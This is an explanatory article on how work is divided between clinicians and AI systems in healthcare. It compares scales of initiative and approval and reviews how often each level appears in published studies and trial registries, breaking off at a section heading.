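# Who acts and who approves in healthcare AI: levels of human initiative and how often each occurs

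## Levels of initiative and how to tell them apart

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn that a patient is getting worse, draft letters and visit notes, and adjust drug doses. The division of work between the program and a person varies a good deal. Some programs, known as clinical decision support, only give a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional) patient-specific information or recommendations, and the clinician decides whether to act on them. Other programs prepare the finished order or message and hold it until a clinician approves it. A few carry out the action without waiting for approval.

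How work is divided between clinicians and an AI system determines who can catch a wrong output before it affects the patient. Suppose two prescribing programs make the same mistake equally often, so their accuracy figures are identical. One gives advice to a doctor, who writes the order herself and can catch the mistake. The other sends orders straight to the pharmacy, without anyone in the clinic checking them first.

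The usual word for what differs here is initiative. Muthusamy, Unuvar and colleagues (2020), in *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration*, define it as the responsibility for taking an action within a collaborative process. They were writing about office software, where a program with no initiative only makes recommendations and a program with full initiative never deals with a human at all. For clinical AI the definition needs one more element, approval, because a good deal of medical software prepares actions that it may not complete. A system's level of initiative is therefore a matter of who starts an action and whose approval the action needs before it takes effect. Four levels cover the possibilities:

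- "AI suggests, human acts": the AI gives a finding, score, alert or recommendation, and nothing happens unless the clinician carries out an action.
- "AI acts, human confirms": the AI produces the finished action (a message, note, order or plan), which takes effect only once a clinician approves it. The recorded approval, by which the clinician takes responsibility for what the AI prepared, is the sign-off.
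- "AI acts, human can veto": the AI's action takes effect unless a human stops or reverses it.
- "AI acts alone": the AI's action takes effect with no human review of the individual case.

The last definition concerns the individual case. A hospital that reviews a sample of automated decisions every month is supervising the system, and may do it well, but each patient's case still went through without a reviewer at the time.

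### Three questions that place a system

Product names are a poor guide to the level. "Copilot", "agent" and even "autonomous" attach to quite different arrangements. Three questions do better.

One way to tell the levels apart is to ask who starts the action, meaning whatever reaches the patient or the record, such as an order, a message or a change of dose. This is different from who starts the program. A doctor who clicks a button to get a draft letter starts the program, but the AI produces the letter. If an alert appears without being requested and the doctor must then write an order, the doctor starts the action, and the level is "AI suggests, human acts".

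One way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. Under "AI suggests, human acts" and "AI acts, human confirms", no action is taken, and the advice goes unread or the draft sits in a queue. Under "AI acts, human can veto" and "AI acts alone", the action goes ahead. To tell those two apart, one has to check whether someone sees the case and has a working way to stop or undo the action. If no one does, or if the veto exists in policy but not in practice, the AI is acting alone. When an action that could have been vetoed goes through, nobody can tell from the lack of a veto whether a clinician reviewed it and agreed or never looked at it.

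One way to tell the levels apart is to compare the work of changing the output with the work of accepting it. A clinician who receives advice has to write the order either way, so disagreeing takes about as much work as agreeing. Approving a finished draft takes a click, while changing it means finding the fault and rewriting. If the clinician can only veto, accepting takes no work, and changing the output requires her to notice, decide and step in before the deadline.

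The answer to this last question is a matter of degree, and it can reveal systems whose official level misdescribes them. A recommendation with an "apply" button that fills in the whole order is effectively a draft. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a system only advises, the clinician still has to write the order or message herself, which takes time and can introduce copying mistakes. Drafting is meant to remove that work, but the work also gave the clinician an occasion to think about the patient. Without it, more depends on the clinician resisting automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. (The opposite fault, automation neglect, is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants.) Ye and colleagues list both over-acceptance and ignored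 alerts among the unsolved problems of systems that queue actions for approval.

The answers apply to a single action, and one product may perform several. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues for classifying each function of a device separately, since its parts for perceiving, planning and executing may have different degrees of autonomy. One example is a robot that guides the placement of dental implants. The dentist approves the path, the robot keeps the work to that path, and the dentist can interrupt at any moment. On the four levels, the path falls under "AI acts, human confirms" if software planned it, and the robot's movements fall under "AI acts, human can veto". Shujaat describes this as the point where the clinician's intent and action become separate, because the dentist authorises the goal and the machine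 carries it out within set limits. Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework empirically, but the advice to classify by function is sound without the rest of it.

A single function can also operate at two levels, depending on the patient. The article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, on the European Union's data protection law, describes partly automated systems, which make the medical decision themselves but request human input in certain instances. Such a system acts alone on some cases and may only make suggestions on those it passes to a person. A single label for the whole system would hide how it sorts the cases, which is the most important thing to know about it.

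### A repeat prescription at each level

Imagine a patient who takes one blood-pressure tablet a day and has a week's supply left.

Under "AI suggests, human acts", the software detects that the supply is low, finds a normal kidney test on file, and recommends a 90-day renewal on the doctor's screen. The doctor opens the prescribing page, picks the drug, enters the dose and quantity, and signs. She can enter 30 days instead of 90. If she ignores the recommendation, the patient gets no tablets.

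Under "AI acts, human confirms", the software fills in the drug, the dose, the 90-day supply and the patient's usual pharmacy, then puts the order in the doctor's inbox. She can send it with one click. If she ignores it, the patient gets no tablets. To prescribe 30 days instead, she has to open the order, edit it and sign it. This might take twenty seconds longer than approving it, which matters more when she has sixty orders to get through in an afternoon.

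Under "AI acts, human can veto", the doctor gets a notice on Monday morning that the order will go to the pharmacy at noon on Tuesday unless she stops it. If she doesn't respond, for example because she is on holiday, the order still goes.

Under "AI acts alone", a patient asks for a refill through an app, and the software checks the record and sends the order to the pharmacy within a minute, without a doctor seeing it. The clinic may review fifty of last month's renewals and tighten the rules, which helps later patients.

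The levels differ in how a mistake can be caught. Suppose a hospital stopped this drug last week because it was harming the patient's kidneys. The discharge letter has not reached the record that the software reads, but the doctor heard about it by phone. If she is writing the order herself, she has to choose the drug by name, and there is a fair chance she remembers the call. If she is approving a finished order, the call helps only if she remembers it before she clicks. If she holds a veto, she must read the notice and make the connection by noon on Tuesday. If the AI acts alone, her knowledge doesn't help, and the pharmacist or the patient has to catch the mistake.

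Less initiative is not always safer. Suppose instead that the renewal is correct and the doctor is busy. If she must act or approve, the patient runs out of tablets; otherwise, the patient gets them. Human inattention thus leads to missed treatment at two of the levels and unchecked treatment at the other two, and which is worse depends on the drug. A clinic that moves from approval to veto because its doctors are slow to clear their inboxes replaces the risk of missed treatment with the risk of unchecked treatment.

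### The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank

Engineers faced these questions long before clinicians did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance and how that control changes with the degree of automation. It introduced a ten-level scale that nearly every later scheme borrows from. Most writers use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), paraphrased below.

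| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Executes that option if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then executes automatically |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then always informs the human |
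| 8 | Executes automatically and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Executes automatically and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The stretch from level 4 to level 7 matters most for medicine, and each step along it changes one thing.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in who carries out the option the computer has picked. At both levels the computer picks the same single option, and nothing happens without a human. At level 4 the human carries the option out, while at level 5 the human approves it and the computer carries it out. As a result, accepting the option at level 5 takes less effort than changing it.

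Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human does not respond. At both levels the computer executes the action and the human can prevent it, but a level 5 system acts only if the human approves, while a level 6 system acts unless the human stops it. When overseers are overloaded, a level 5 system therefore fails to act, whereas a level 6 system continues to act when they are least able to check it.

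At level 6 the human learns of the action while there is still time to prevent it, and at level 7 only after it has happened. The practical difference depends on how long the human has to veto the action. Three working days is a real opportunity to veto a referral, but ninety seconds in the middle of a ward round is little different from level 7.

Levels 2 to 4 correspond to "AI suggests, human acts", level 5 to "AI acts, human confirms", and level 6 to "AI acts, human can veto". Where level 7 fits depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If the computer books an appointment and then notifies the clinic, someone can cancel the booking, so the human has a late veto. If the computer gives an injection and then notifies the nurse, the information may help with the next injection, but the AI acted alone on this one because nobody can undo it. Levels 8 to 10 differ in what the human finds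 out afterwards, but nobody gets the case to review at any of these levels.

Muthusamy and colleagues divide the scale differently, grouping levels 2 to 4 as recommending and levels 5 to 10 as executing with less and less human oversight. This is a fair description of what the software does, but it groups programs that wait for human approval with programs that act regardless of human input. For patient safety, the line between levels 5 and 6 deserves at least as much attention as the line between levels 4 and 5. Muthusamy and colleagues speak well of an arrangement close to level 6, in which the software decides, notifies a human and acts within a set time unless someone cancels. They say the choice of level should depend on how well the software works, how bad a wrong decision would be, and whether anyone could compensate for it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues,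 in which more automation clearly helped with routine tasks but did harm in exceptional cases and failures, and left people less aware of the situation they were supposed to monitor.

The scale gives a whole job one number, which is a known weakness. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by splitting the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A heart monitor may be highly automated in the first two stages and leave the rest to people. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. When levels are ranked, people are also tempted to treat the highest as the goal, and Shujaat warns against reading the dental framework that way.

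### Scales made for healthcare

American doctors bill insurers using a set of codes called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Since January 2022, an appendix to the codes has sorted AI software into three classes, assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divided the autonomous class into three levels. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, who helped write the appendix, explain the classes in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022) by what each leaves to the physician. Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and the physician analyses, interprets and reports it. Augmentative software also analyses or measures. In their example, it estimates from a CT scan how well blood flows through a narrowed coronary artery, and the physician interprets the figure. Autonomous software interprets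 the data and reaches the conclusion itself, as when it examines images of the retina for diabetic damage without needing a physician to read them.

The CPT Editorial Panel revised Appendix S in May 2026. According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had struggled most to distinguish assistive from augmentative software, and physicians wanted to know when software output could stand without their interpretation. In the current text, the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, augmentative software differs from assistive software in that it derives a new parameter, such as an index, a score or a classification. The three autonomous levels are now roughly as follows. At level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject it.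 At level II the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to negate an impending action, for instance through an alert. At level III the software starts treatment automatically, and the treatment continues unless a physician intervenes.

The revision also clarified level II. In the earlier wording of the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, level II software initiated options with an alert or opportunity for override, "which may require physician or other QHP action to implement" (a QHP is a qualified health professional). Level II therefore covered both actions that proceed unless someone overrides them and actions that wait for a physician. The new wording drops the clause about needing a physician to implement, so level II is now much more plainly a veto level. This matters when comparing codes from before and after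 the change.

A second scale, from research on machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised for clinicians, has three classes. A device is assistive when its contribution overlaps with the clinician's and the clinician provides the decision, as when the clinician must confirm or approve the device's information or decision. A device provides autonomous information when its contribution is separate from the clinician's, as when it measures brain volume and the clinician uses the measurement. A device provides an autonomous decision when it makes the decision for the clinical task, which either a clinician or the device then carries out. The classification is based on each device's official description and indications for use, so it reflects the manufacturer's intended use and may not match how the device is used on a busy ward.

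Ye and colleagues built the third scale, which covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used it to work out what evidence a system needs before clinicians rely on it. An L0 system explains general concepts, such as what an MRI scan is. An L1 system reorganises existing information, for example by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. An L2 system makes a recommendation about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but takes no action and does not alter the record. An L3 system gathers the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for sign-off.

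| Level of initiative | Sheridan scale | US billing taxonomy (2026) | Device scale | Language-model scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human acts | 2 to 4 | Assistive; augmentative; autonomous I | Assistive; autonomous information; autonomous decision, if a clinician enacts it | L2 (L0 and L1 give information without recommending) |
| AI acts, human confirms | 5 | No class of its own; autonomous I is nearest | Assistive, if the clinician approves a finished product | L3 |
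| AI acts, human can veto | 6; 7 if someone can undo the action | Autonomous II; autonomous III, if a clinician follows the case | Autonomous decision, if the device enacts it | None |
| AI acts alone | 7 if nobody can undo the action; 8 to 10 | Autonomous III, if clinicians review only overall performance | Autonomous decision, if the device enacts it | None |

### Where the scales fail to line up

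Some classes in the table match a single level of initiative. For example, augmentative software makes suggestions, and an L3 system waits for confirmation. Four classes can each cover two or more levels: autonomous I and autonomous III in the billing taxonomy, and assistive and autonomous decision on the device scale. They overlap levels because the scales were designed to measure something other than initiative.

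The billing taxonomy classifies software by who interprets the data. This suits the purpose of paying physicians for their work, but it means that software can be called "autonomous" even if it cannot act on its conclusions. Autonomous level I software interprets the case without help, but nothing happens unless a physician takes up its recommendation. On the scale of initiative, it belongs with the simplest alert. The taxonomy also has no separate category for finished work that awaits approval. A program that recommends a drug in a sentence and a program that writes out the whole prescription for signature would both fit level I, though the repeat prescription shows how different the doctor's work is in each case. Level III requires physicians to oversee and review performance, typically over multiple interventions. Whether that amounts to a veto or to the AI acting alone depends on whether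 a physician is following the individual patient or reading a summary of many.

The device scale also blurs the border between suggesting and handing over finished work for approval. Its assistive class covers any device whose information or decision the user must confirm or approve. One such device marks possible cancers on a breast scan, and the radiologist confirms or dismisses each mark while writing her own report. Another scores a whole night of sleep recordings, which a qualified clinician must verify. The breast device makes suggestions, while the sleep device comes much closer to handing over finished work. Because both are classed as assistive, we can't tell from a count of assistive devices how many belong to each level.

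The class of autonomous decisions has a similar problem, because whether a device is autonomous can depend on which action is meant. The class includes software that flags a suspected stroke so that a radiologist reads the scan sooner. If the flag moves the scan up the list without anyone's approval, the AI has acted alone in setting the reading order but has only suggested a diagnosis. The class also includes the diabetic eye examination, in which no physician reviews the reading, but a specialist who receives the referral decides on treatment.

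The language-model scale ends at L3, where execution requires a clinician's independent review. Ye and colleagues expect future systems to carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without approval of each action, but they give such systems no level. L1 ranks below L2 because extracting a medication list takes less clinical reasoning than recommending a scan. But if the extracted list goes into the patient's record unchecked, the L1 system has acted more independently than the L2 system, which only recommends the scan.

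*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for medical agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools over several steps. Its lowest level, assisted autonomy, includes both software that offers candidate findings and software that pre-fills a report for confirmation, so it too merges suggesting with drafting. A level number is nearly useless without the name of its scale, because across these publications "level 3" can mean a draft awaiting signature (Ye and colleagues), bounded execution under a clinician's supervision (Shujaat), treatment that runs until a physician intervenes (the billing taxonomy), or a complete clinical workflow with minimal oversight (Zhu and colleagues, who add that no current system fully achieves it).

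### The order of judgement

The level of initiative does not determine whether the clinician sees the AI's answer before or after forming her own view. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions in medicine and other fields, calls these two arrangements AI-first and AI-follow assistance. In AI-first assistance, the user sees the case and the AI's answer together. In AI-follow assistance, the user makes a preliminary judgement, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Other researchers call these the concurrent and sequential paradigms, or one-step and two-step workflows.

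At the level "AI suggests, human acts", a radiologist may open a chest X-ray with the AI's marks already on it, or she may record her own reading before revealing the marks (AI-follow assistance). Either way, nothing happens to the patient until she writes her report, but the order affects the evidence that her judgement was her own. When she agrees with marks that were there from the start, nobody can tell whether she would have found the same spots alone. With AI-follow assistance, her first answer is on record, so researchers can count how often she changed it and check whether the change was for the better. Experimenters who study reliance on AI often use it for this reason.

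The review also describes request-driven assistance, secondary assistance and delegation. In request-driven assistance, the AI's answer stays hidden until the user asks for it, which gives her more time to deliberate. Asking for advice does not change the level of initiative, since she still has to act on it. Secondary assistance gives information relevant to the decision, such as a risk category for diabetes in pregnancy, but not an answer. In delegation, the human or the AI hands the decision to the other. In some of the experiments, people handed decisions to the AI without seeing its answer and could not supervise it later. The AI acted alone on those decisions, whatever the level of the overall system.

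Drafts mostly follow the AI-first order, because the finished text is usually on the screen when the clinician starts to think. The definition of "AI acts, human confirms" does not require this order. A clinic could have its doctors note their own plan before the draft appears, but this would lose much of the time the draft was meant to save.

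## Which levels appear in published studies

No published review seems to have sorted healthcare papers by who starts an action and whose approval it needs. Several teams have counted similar features, such as the order in which the clinician and the AI give their answers, the clinical task the AI helps with, or the system's place on the Sheridan scale. In most of these counts, "AI suggests, human acts" is by far the most common level. Its lead is probably real, but it is partly due to how reviewers choose studies and how researchers design them, and one review found nearly the opposite.

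### Counts by pattern of interaction

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, by a team at Johns Hopkins University, comes closest to a count of initiative. The team searched five databases for studies from 2013 to June 2023 in which people made decisions with an AI's help, screened 3,412 papers and kept 105. Two researchers divided the papers and recorded who did what in each study, and in what order. One researcher then checked the records for consistency. Some papers tested more than one arrangement, so the 105 papers gave 131 sequences. AI-first assistance occurred 67 times and AI-follow assistance, where the user answers before seeing the AI's answer, 28 times.

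Twenty-six of the papers came from healthcare, more than from any other field, partly because the team searched the medical database PubMed. The table lists the patterns the team found in those papers. The last column is an interpretation, since the team did not code levels of initiative.

| Pattern in healthcare studies | Times found | Nearest level of initiative |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | 14 | AI suggests, human acts |
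| Secondary assistance (relevant information, but no answer) | 7 | AI suggests, human acts |
| AI-follow assistance | 4 | AI suggests, human acts |
| Request-driven assistance | 4 | AI suggests, human acts |
| User-guided adjustment (the user corrects the AI or changes its inputs) | 3 | Usually AI suggests, human acts |
| AI-guided dialogue (the AI asks for information, then answers) | 1 | Usually AI suggests, human acts |
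| Delegation | 1 | AI acts alone, if nobody reviews the case |
| Other patterns | 5 | Depends on the study |

The numbers add up to 39, but one study can show several patterns, so 39 is not the number of studies. Percentages are risky for the same reason. In the team's chart, secondary assistance makes up 17% of the healthcare patterns, but 7 out of 39 is nearly 18%.

Delegation, the only pattern in which the AI might act alone, occurred once in healthcare and nine times across all fields. In some of those nine, the AI decided which cases to hand to a person. In one, the user could object to the AI's allocation and take the decision back, which is about the closest thing to a veto in these experiments.

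The table has no row for "AI acts, human confirms". The team looked for tasks in which someone chooses among discrete options, such as whether a patient is at high or low risk. Writing a referral letter is not that kind of task, so the search did not cover studies of drafted letters and notes. Their absence from the table doesn't show that they are rare.

Suggestion is also the most common level in a larger and cruder count. *Preliminary Evidence of the Use of Generative AI in Health Care* (Khuntia, 2024) sorted 161 articles from January 2020 to May 2023 into three classes. The AI assisted in 141 articles, by finding, collating or filtering information. It guided in 13, for example by recommending treatments or supplying a checklist. It automated in the remaining 7, by minimising or eliminating the human provider's part in a service. Assisting and guiding are both forms of suggestion, so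 suggestion would account for 154 of the 161 articles.

That total needs some caution. Khuntia's scheme has no class for finished work awaiting approval, so a coder would have to file a drafted letter under assisting or automating. The automation class also combines systems that leave a clinician a small role with systems that leave none. The sample is unusual too. Despite the title, Khuntia searched for "artificial intelligence" in general, then excluded 8,936 articles because a government or government agency had funded the work, which Khuntia treated as a conflict of interest. Public money pays for much clinical research, so the remaining 161 articles are hardly typical of it.

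### What the searches let in

Reviewers who study collaboration reasonably leave out systems that work without people, so their totals don't measure how common such systems are.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, searched for studies published between 1 January 2015 and 27 October 2025. Two reviewers screened the papers independently, and the team extracted the data from every included study twice. They kept 140 studies from 17,463 records: 88 on diagnosis, 26 on treatment decisions and planning, 20 on screening or triage, and 11 on administration and documentation (some studies belong to more than one group). They excluded fully autonomous AI without human input, so "AI acts alone" could not appear as the level of a whole system, however many such studies were published.

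*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review of eye care, included autonomous systems but analysed them separately. Of its 109 reports, 89 covered systems that work with a clinician and 20 covered autonomous ones. The rule that Strong and colleagues used would have excluded those 20.

Even the figure of 20 may be low, because the reviewers accepted an autonomous system only if researchers had shown it working in real clinics. A study of a collaborative system had only to design or evaluate one. But eye care is one of the few fields where software already examines patients without a physician reading the images, so 20 in 109 is not a reliable ratio for medicine as a whole.

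The clearest evidence of "AI acts, human confirms" is in the documentation studies that Strong and colleagues found. In all 11, a clinician, medical coder or pharmacist had to review and sign off the AI's output, such as billing codes, a draft note or a structured patient history. In one long-running field study, specialists who check hospital records described the AI's codes as a "rough draft", which they corrected while keeping full responsibility for the result. Strong and colleagues advise against pooling such studies with diagnostic ones, because the person is approving the AI's output rather than working with the AI towards a diagnosis. They also warn that this arrangement can create hidden checking work or lead people to check passively.

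Approval is probably more common in the sample than the count of 11 studies suggests, because some of the other studies also clearly involve finished work. In several, software outlines organs or tumours on a scan and a person then reviews the outlines. In others, clinicians accept or reject a treatment plan. Strong and colleagues recorded the form of collaboration in each study, with separate entries for second readers, systems that propose work for verification, and systems that defer some cases to people, but the main text of their article gives totals by clinical task, not by form of collaboration.

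If all 26 treatment studies belonged with the 11 documentation studies, at most 37 of the 140 studies would fall under "AI acts, human confirms", leaving at least 103. Suggestion would lose its majority only if about a third of those 103 also involved finished work. This is possible, since a lot of scan software now draws outlines, but many studies would have to be misfiled.

In deferral, an AI settles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a specialist. The specialist's involvement makes the study eligible as collaboration, even if nobody reviews the cases the AI keeps. A review that excludes fully autonomous AI could therefore have included a few systems that act alone on some patients.

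The mix of tasks a reviewer includes also affects which levels appear most often. A 2026 scoping review by You and Li covered 85 publications on how doctors and AI divide their work. According to *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the review's main result was that the pattern of collaboration varied with the risk of the clinical task and how automatic the task was. If that is right, a reviewer who collects mostly diagnostic studies will find mostly suggestion and one who collects studies of paperwork will find mostly approval, so neither total is a fair estimate for healthcare in general.

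### Experiments that settle the level in advance

Many of the diagnostic studies are reader studies, which compare how clinicians interpret cases with and without the AI. Of the 88 diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues found, 67 compared people working alone to people working with an AI. In 42 of those 67, several clinicians read the same cases or each clinician worked under both conditions.

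A reader study compares human answers in two conditions, so researchers who use this design have already chosen "AI suggests, human acts." As a benchmark, they also measured how well the AI did alone in 36 of the 67 comparisons, but that doesn't mean anyone let it report a scan to a patient.

There are sound reasons to run studies this way. The cases have known answers, the researchers can control the conditions, and a mistake harms nobody. But it follows that a count of papers gives a short experiment the same weight as a system that has run in a hospital for years. Only 11 of the 140 studies focused on implementation. (These are not the same thing as the 11 documentation studies, despite the matching number.)

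Other reviewers have narrowed the field further. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, 26 of them surveys. Participants judged images or videos in 29 studies, written cases in 12 and heart tracings in 4. At the full-text stage, the reviewers removed 209 papers whose researchers varied nothing that might affect how people work with an AI, and another 222 that had too few participants. Both rules make sense for a review of what influences decisions, but they favour experiments over reports from a clinic that installed one system, in one form, for a small staff.

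Experiments also make it harder to distinguish a suggestion from finished work. On a ward, accepting a suggestion takes more work than approving a draft. In most experiments, however, the task ends with the participant's answer, so agreeing with the AI takes a click or a few words, and no order follows. The difference in effort that separates the two levels is therefore absent, and a coder who classifies such a study as suggestion is describing the clinical arrangement the experimenters had in mind.

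In 39 of the 105 papers in the Johns Hopkins review, there was no working AI, and the researchers simulated its output or had a person secretly supply it. This is a good way to study how people respond to advice, but it means that how often suggestion appears in these papers reflects what researchers want to study, which may be quite different from what hospitals have bought.

### A contrary count from predictive analytics

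One team did apply the Sheridan scale to healthcare papers, and their result looks very different. Lopes, Faria and Santos (2024), in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed software that predicts what will happen in an organisation or recommends what to do about it. They searched for the phrases "predictive analytics in healthcare" and "prescriptive analytics in healthcare" in papers from 2006 to 2022, and kept 43 studies out of 5,328 records. They could assign a level to only 24:

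| Sheridan level | Studies | Level of initiative, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 4: suggests one option | 3 | AI suggests, human acts |
| 5: executes the option if the human approves | 10 | AI acts, human confirms |
| 7: executes automatically, then informs the human | 11 | AI acts alone, or AI acts, human can veto |

Taken literally, the findings of Lopes and colleagues mean that systems that suggest actions are the rarest and systems that act without asking are the most common. If these findings were right, they would cast serious doubt on the claim that suggestion dominates.

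The coding rules can't support that conclusion. Each level has three conditions, and a system has to meet at least one of them. One condition, access to data for evaluating the situation, is the same for every level from 2 to 10, so a program with that access qualifies for all nine. Levels 7, 8, 9 and 10 have the same three conditions. The coders must have relied on the short description of each level, or on their own judgement, to choose between levels.

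The bigger problem is what counts as an action. An algorithm can qualify for level 7 by producing structured information about a clinical or organisational process. For example, a program might calculate each patient's risk of returning to hospital and show it on a nurse's screen. Nobody approves the calculation, and the program informs the nurse automatically, so it could be classed as level 7. But on the four levels of initiative, the program only makes a suggestion, because nothing happens to the patient unless the nurse acts.

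The results fit this explanation. All 11 systems at level 7 were predictive, while the four prescriptive systems, which recommend a course of action, were all at level 5. Systems that only make forecasts are unlikely to have more freedom to act than prescriptive ones. It is much more likely that the predictive systems scored highly because they produced their forecasts without human involvement.

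Most of these systems had never been in a position to act, because six of the 11 studies at level 7 were what Lopes and colleagues call case studies, in which researchers evaluated algorithms on a dataset without developing a prototype. Only 4 of the 43 studies in the review described a system that an organisation had fully put into use. Eleven papers are also too few to establish the trend towards greater autonomy that Lopes and colleagues saw, with level 7 peaking in 2021.

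If all 11 systems at level 7 were really making suggestions, the count would be 14 systems that make suggestions and 10 that wait for approval. That lead is much narrower than in the other reviews, which may mean that approval is common in hospital management software. But the loose conditions also apply to level 5, and the 19 studies that Lopes and colleagues couldn't classify would be enough to reverse the order.

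Rating systems on a scale of automation does not always produce such high levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 systems outside healthcare that help analysts explore data through charts, and places 18 of them at the level where the computer suggests a few options. This gives some reason to think that the preference for suggestion isn't limited to medicine or explained only by its rules about who may treat patients.

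### Coding levels from written reports

Researchers usually describe the algorithm in detail but often say much less about who had to approve its output. This was part of the trouble Lopes and colleagues had, and it would face anyone who tries to work out a system's level from a paper.

Khuntia's review gives an idea of how unreliable the coding can be. Two raters sorted the articles, mainly from their titles, abstracts and introductions, and agreed 92% of the time. This sounds excellent, but nearly all the articles belonged to one class, so the raters would have agreed 83% of the time by chance. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

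κ = (0.919 − 0.830) / (1 − 0.830) ≈ 0.53

The raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final classification. When ChatGPT sorted the same articles, its kappa against that classification was 0.94. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a settled scheme to a short text, but it is no evidence that the abstracts contained the facts needed to identify the level.

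To examine the coding problem, Woolley and colleagues had two expert reviewers and six language models independently code 15 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Five of the models were small enough to run locally, and the sixth was GPT-5.6 Sol, a large commercial model. For each trial, the coders answered true, false or uncertain for 29 categories, which gave 3,480 answers. They used only the registry entries, not attached documents or later publications. Woolley and colleagues deliberately included trials they expected to be hard to classify, so their totals are a poor guide to how common each arrangement is.

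By consensus, the coders classified 13 of the 15 trials as AI-first assistance, where the AI makes a suggestion and the human decides. They also classified 9 of the 15 as "human-on-the-loop", where the AI acts and a human oversees it. They could choose several categories for one trial, so at least 7 trials received both labels. Both labels could fit a product with several functions, but they conflict when applied to a single action.

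The coders agreed least on the questions that determine the level. On average, 7.6 of the 8 coders agreed on whether the AI was a tool, which was true in nearly every case. Only 5.3 agreed on AI-first assistance (the most frequent arrangement), 4.9 on AI-follow assistance, and 4.1 on human-on-the-loop. With three possible answers, at least three of the eight coders must give the same one, so 4.1 is not far above the minimum.

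The human reviewers answered "uncertain" more often than the models did, although the instructions told both to do so when an entry lacked the necessary information. For AI-first assistance, the humans' consensus was the opposite of the models' in 6 of the 15 trials. The models had six of the eight votes, so the headline figure of 13 depends heavily on their giving definite answers. A reviewer who used such models to code thousands of papers would get a complete table, but the models would have guessed much of the missing information.

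Two of the trial entries lack the information needed to identify the level. In one trial, which began in 2008, an expert system (a program that follows rules written by people) tailored letters to parents who smoked, using a test for nicotine exposure on their babies' nappies. The entry doesn't show whether a health professional reviewed the letters before they went out. If someone approved each letter, the level was "AI acts, human confirms". If nobody approved the letters or had a chance to stop them, the AI acted alone.

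The other trial concerned rehabilitation after a joint replacement. A device assessed how patients walked, and patients received a report and six personalised exercises. Nurses checked that patients could do the exercises and removed any unsuitable ones. Woolley and colleagues could not establish whether the device or the nurses had chosen the exercises. If the nurses chose them using the report, the device made a suggestion. If the device chose them, the nurses were either approving its plan or vetoing parts of it, depending on whether the plan would have gone ahead if they had done nothing.

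Better reporting would help. Two guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports of randomised trials, already ask researchers to describe how humans and the AI interact. But a 2022 review by Plana and colleagues, cited by Woolley and colleagues, found that none of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare followed CONSORT-AI completely.

Even a full description of the workflow would not show whether people noticed the AI's output. Woolley and colleagues argue that if a person fails to notice the output an AI presents, there has probably been no interaction at all. A nurse may have the right under the protocol to stop an action, but only data from the trial could show whether she saw the notice in time. Coders who work from protocols and registry entries have to assume that the veto could be used in practice.

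The choice of label can matter as much as the missing facts. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 analysis of registry data, contains 6 semi-autonomous trials by one label and 184 by another.

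## Which levels appear in registered trials and authorised devices

Both of those numbers come from *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, a census by Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Rokach tried to find every AI trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and record, among other things, how far each AI could act without a clinician's approval. The census covers 8,532 trials up to the end of April 2026, far more than any of the literature reviews. Like most of them, it finds that suggestion is the most common level, but its labels are too loosely defined to show by how much.

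Rokach began with a keyword search that included broad terms such as "model" and "algorithm". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then estimated how likely each trial was to involve AI. Rokach included trials rated at 95% or above and excluded those at 20% or below. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the rest, and a manual review settled cases where the models' results conflicted or were uncertain. Claude also assigned most of the other labels, including the level of autonomy, from the registry text. Rokach gives no figure for how well these labels match a human coder's. This gap matters because Woolley and colleagues found that language models often give a definite answer where human reviewers say they are uncertain.

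### Trials by stage and by autonomy

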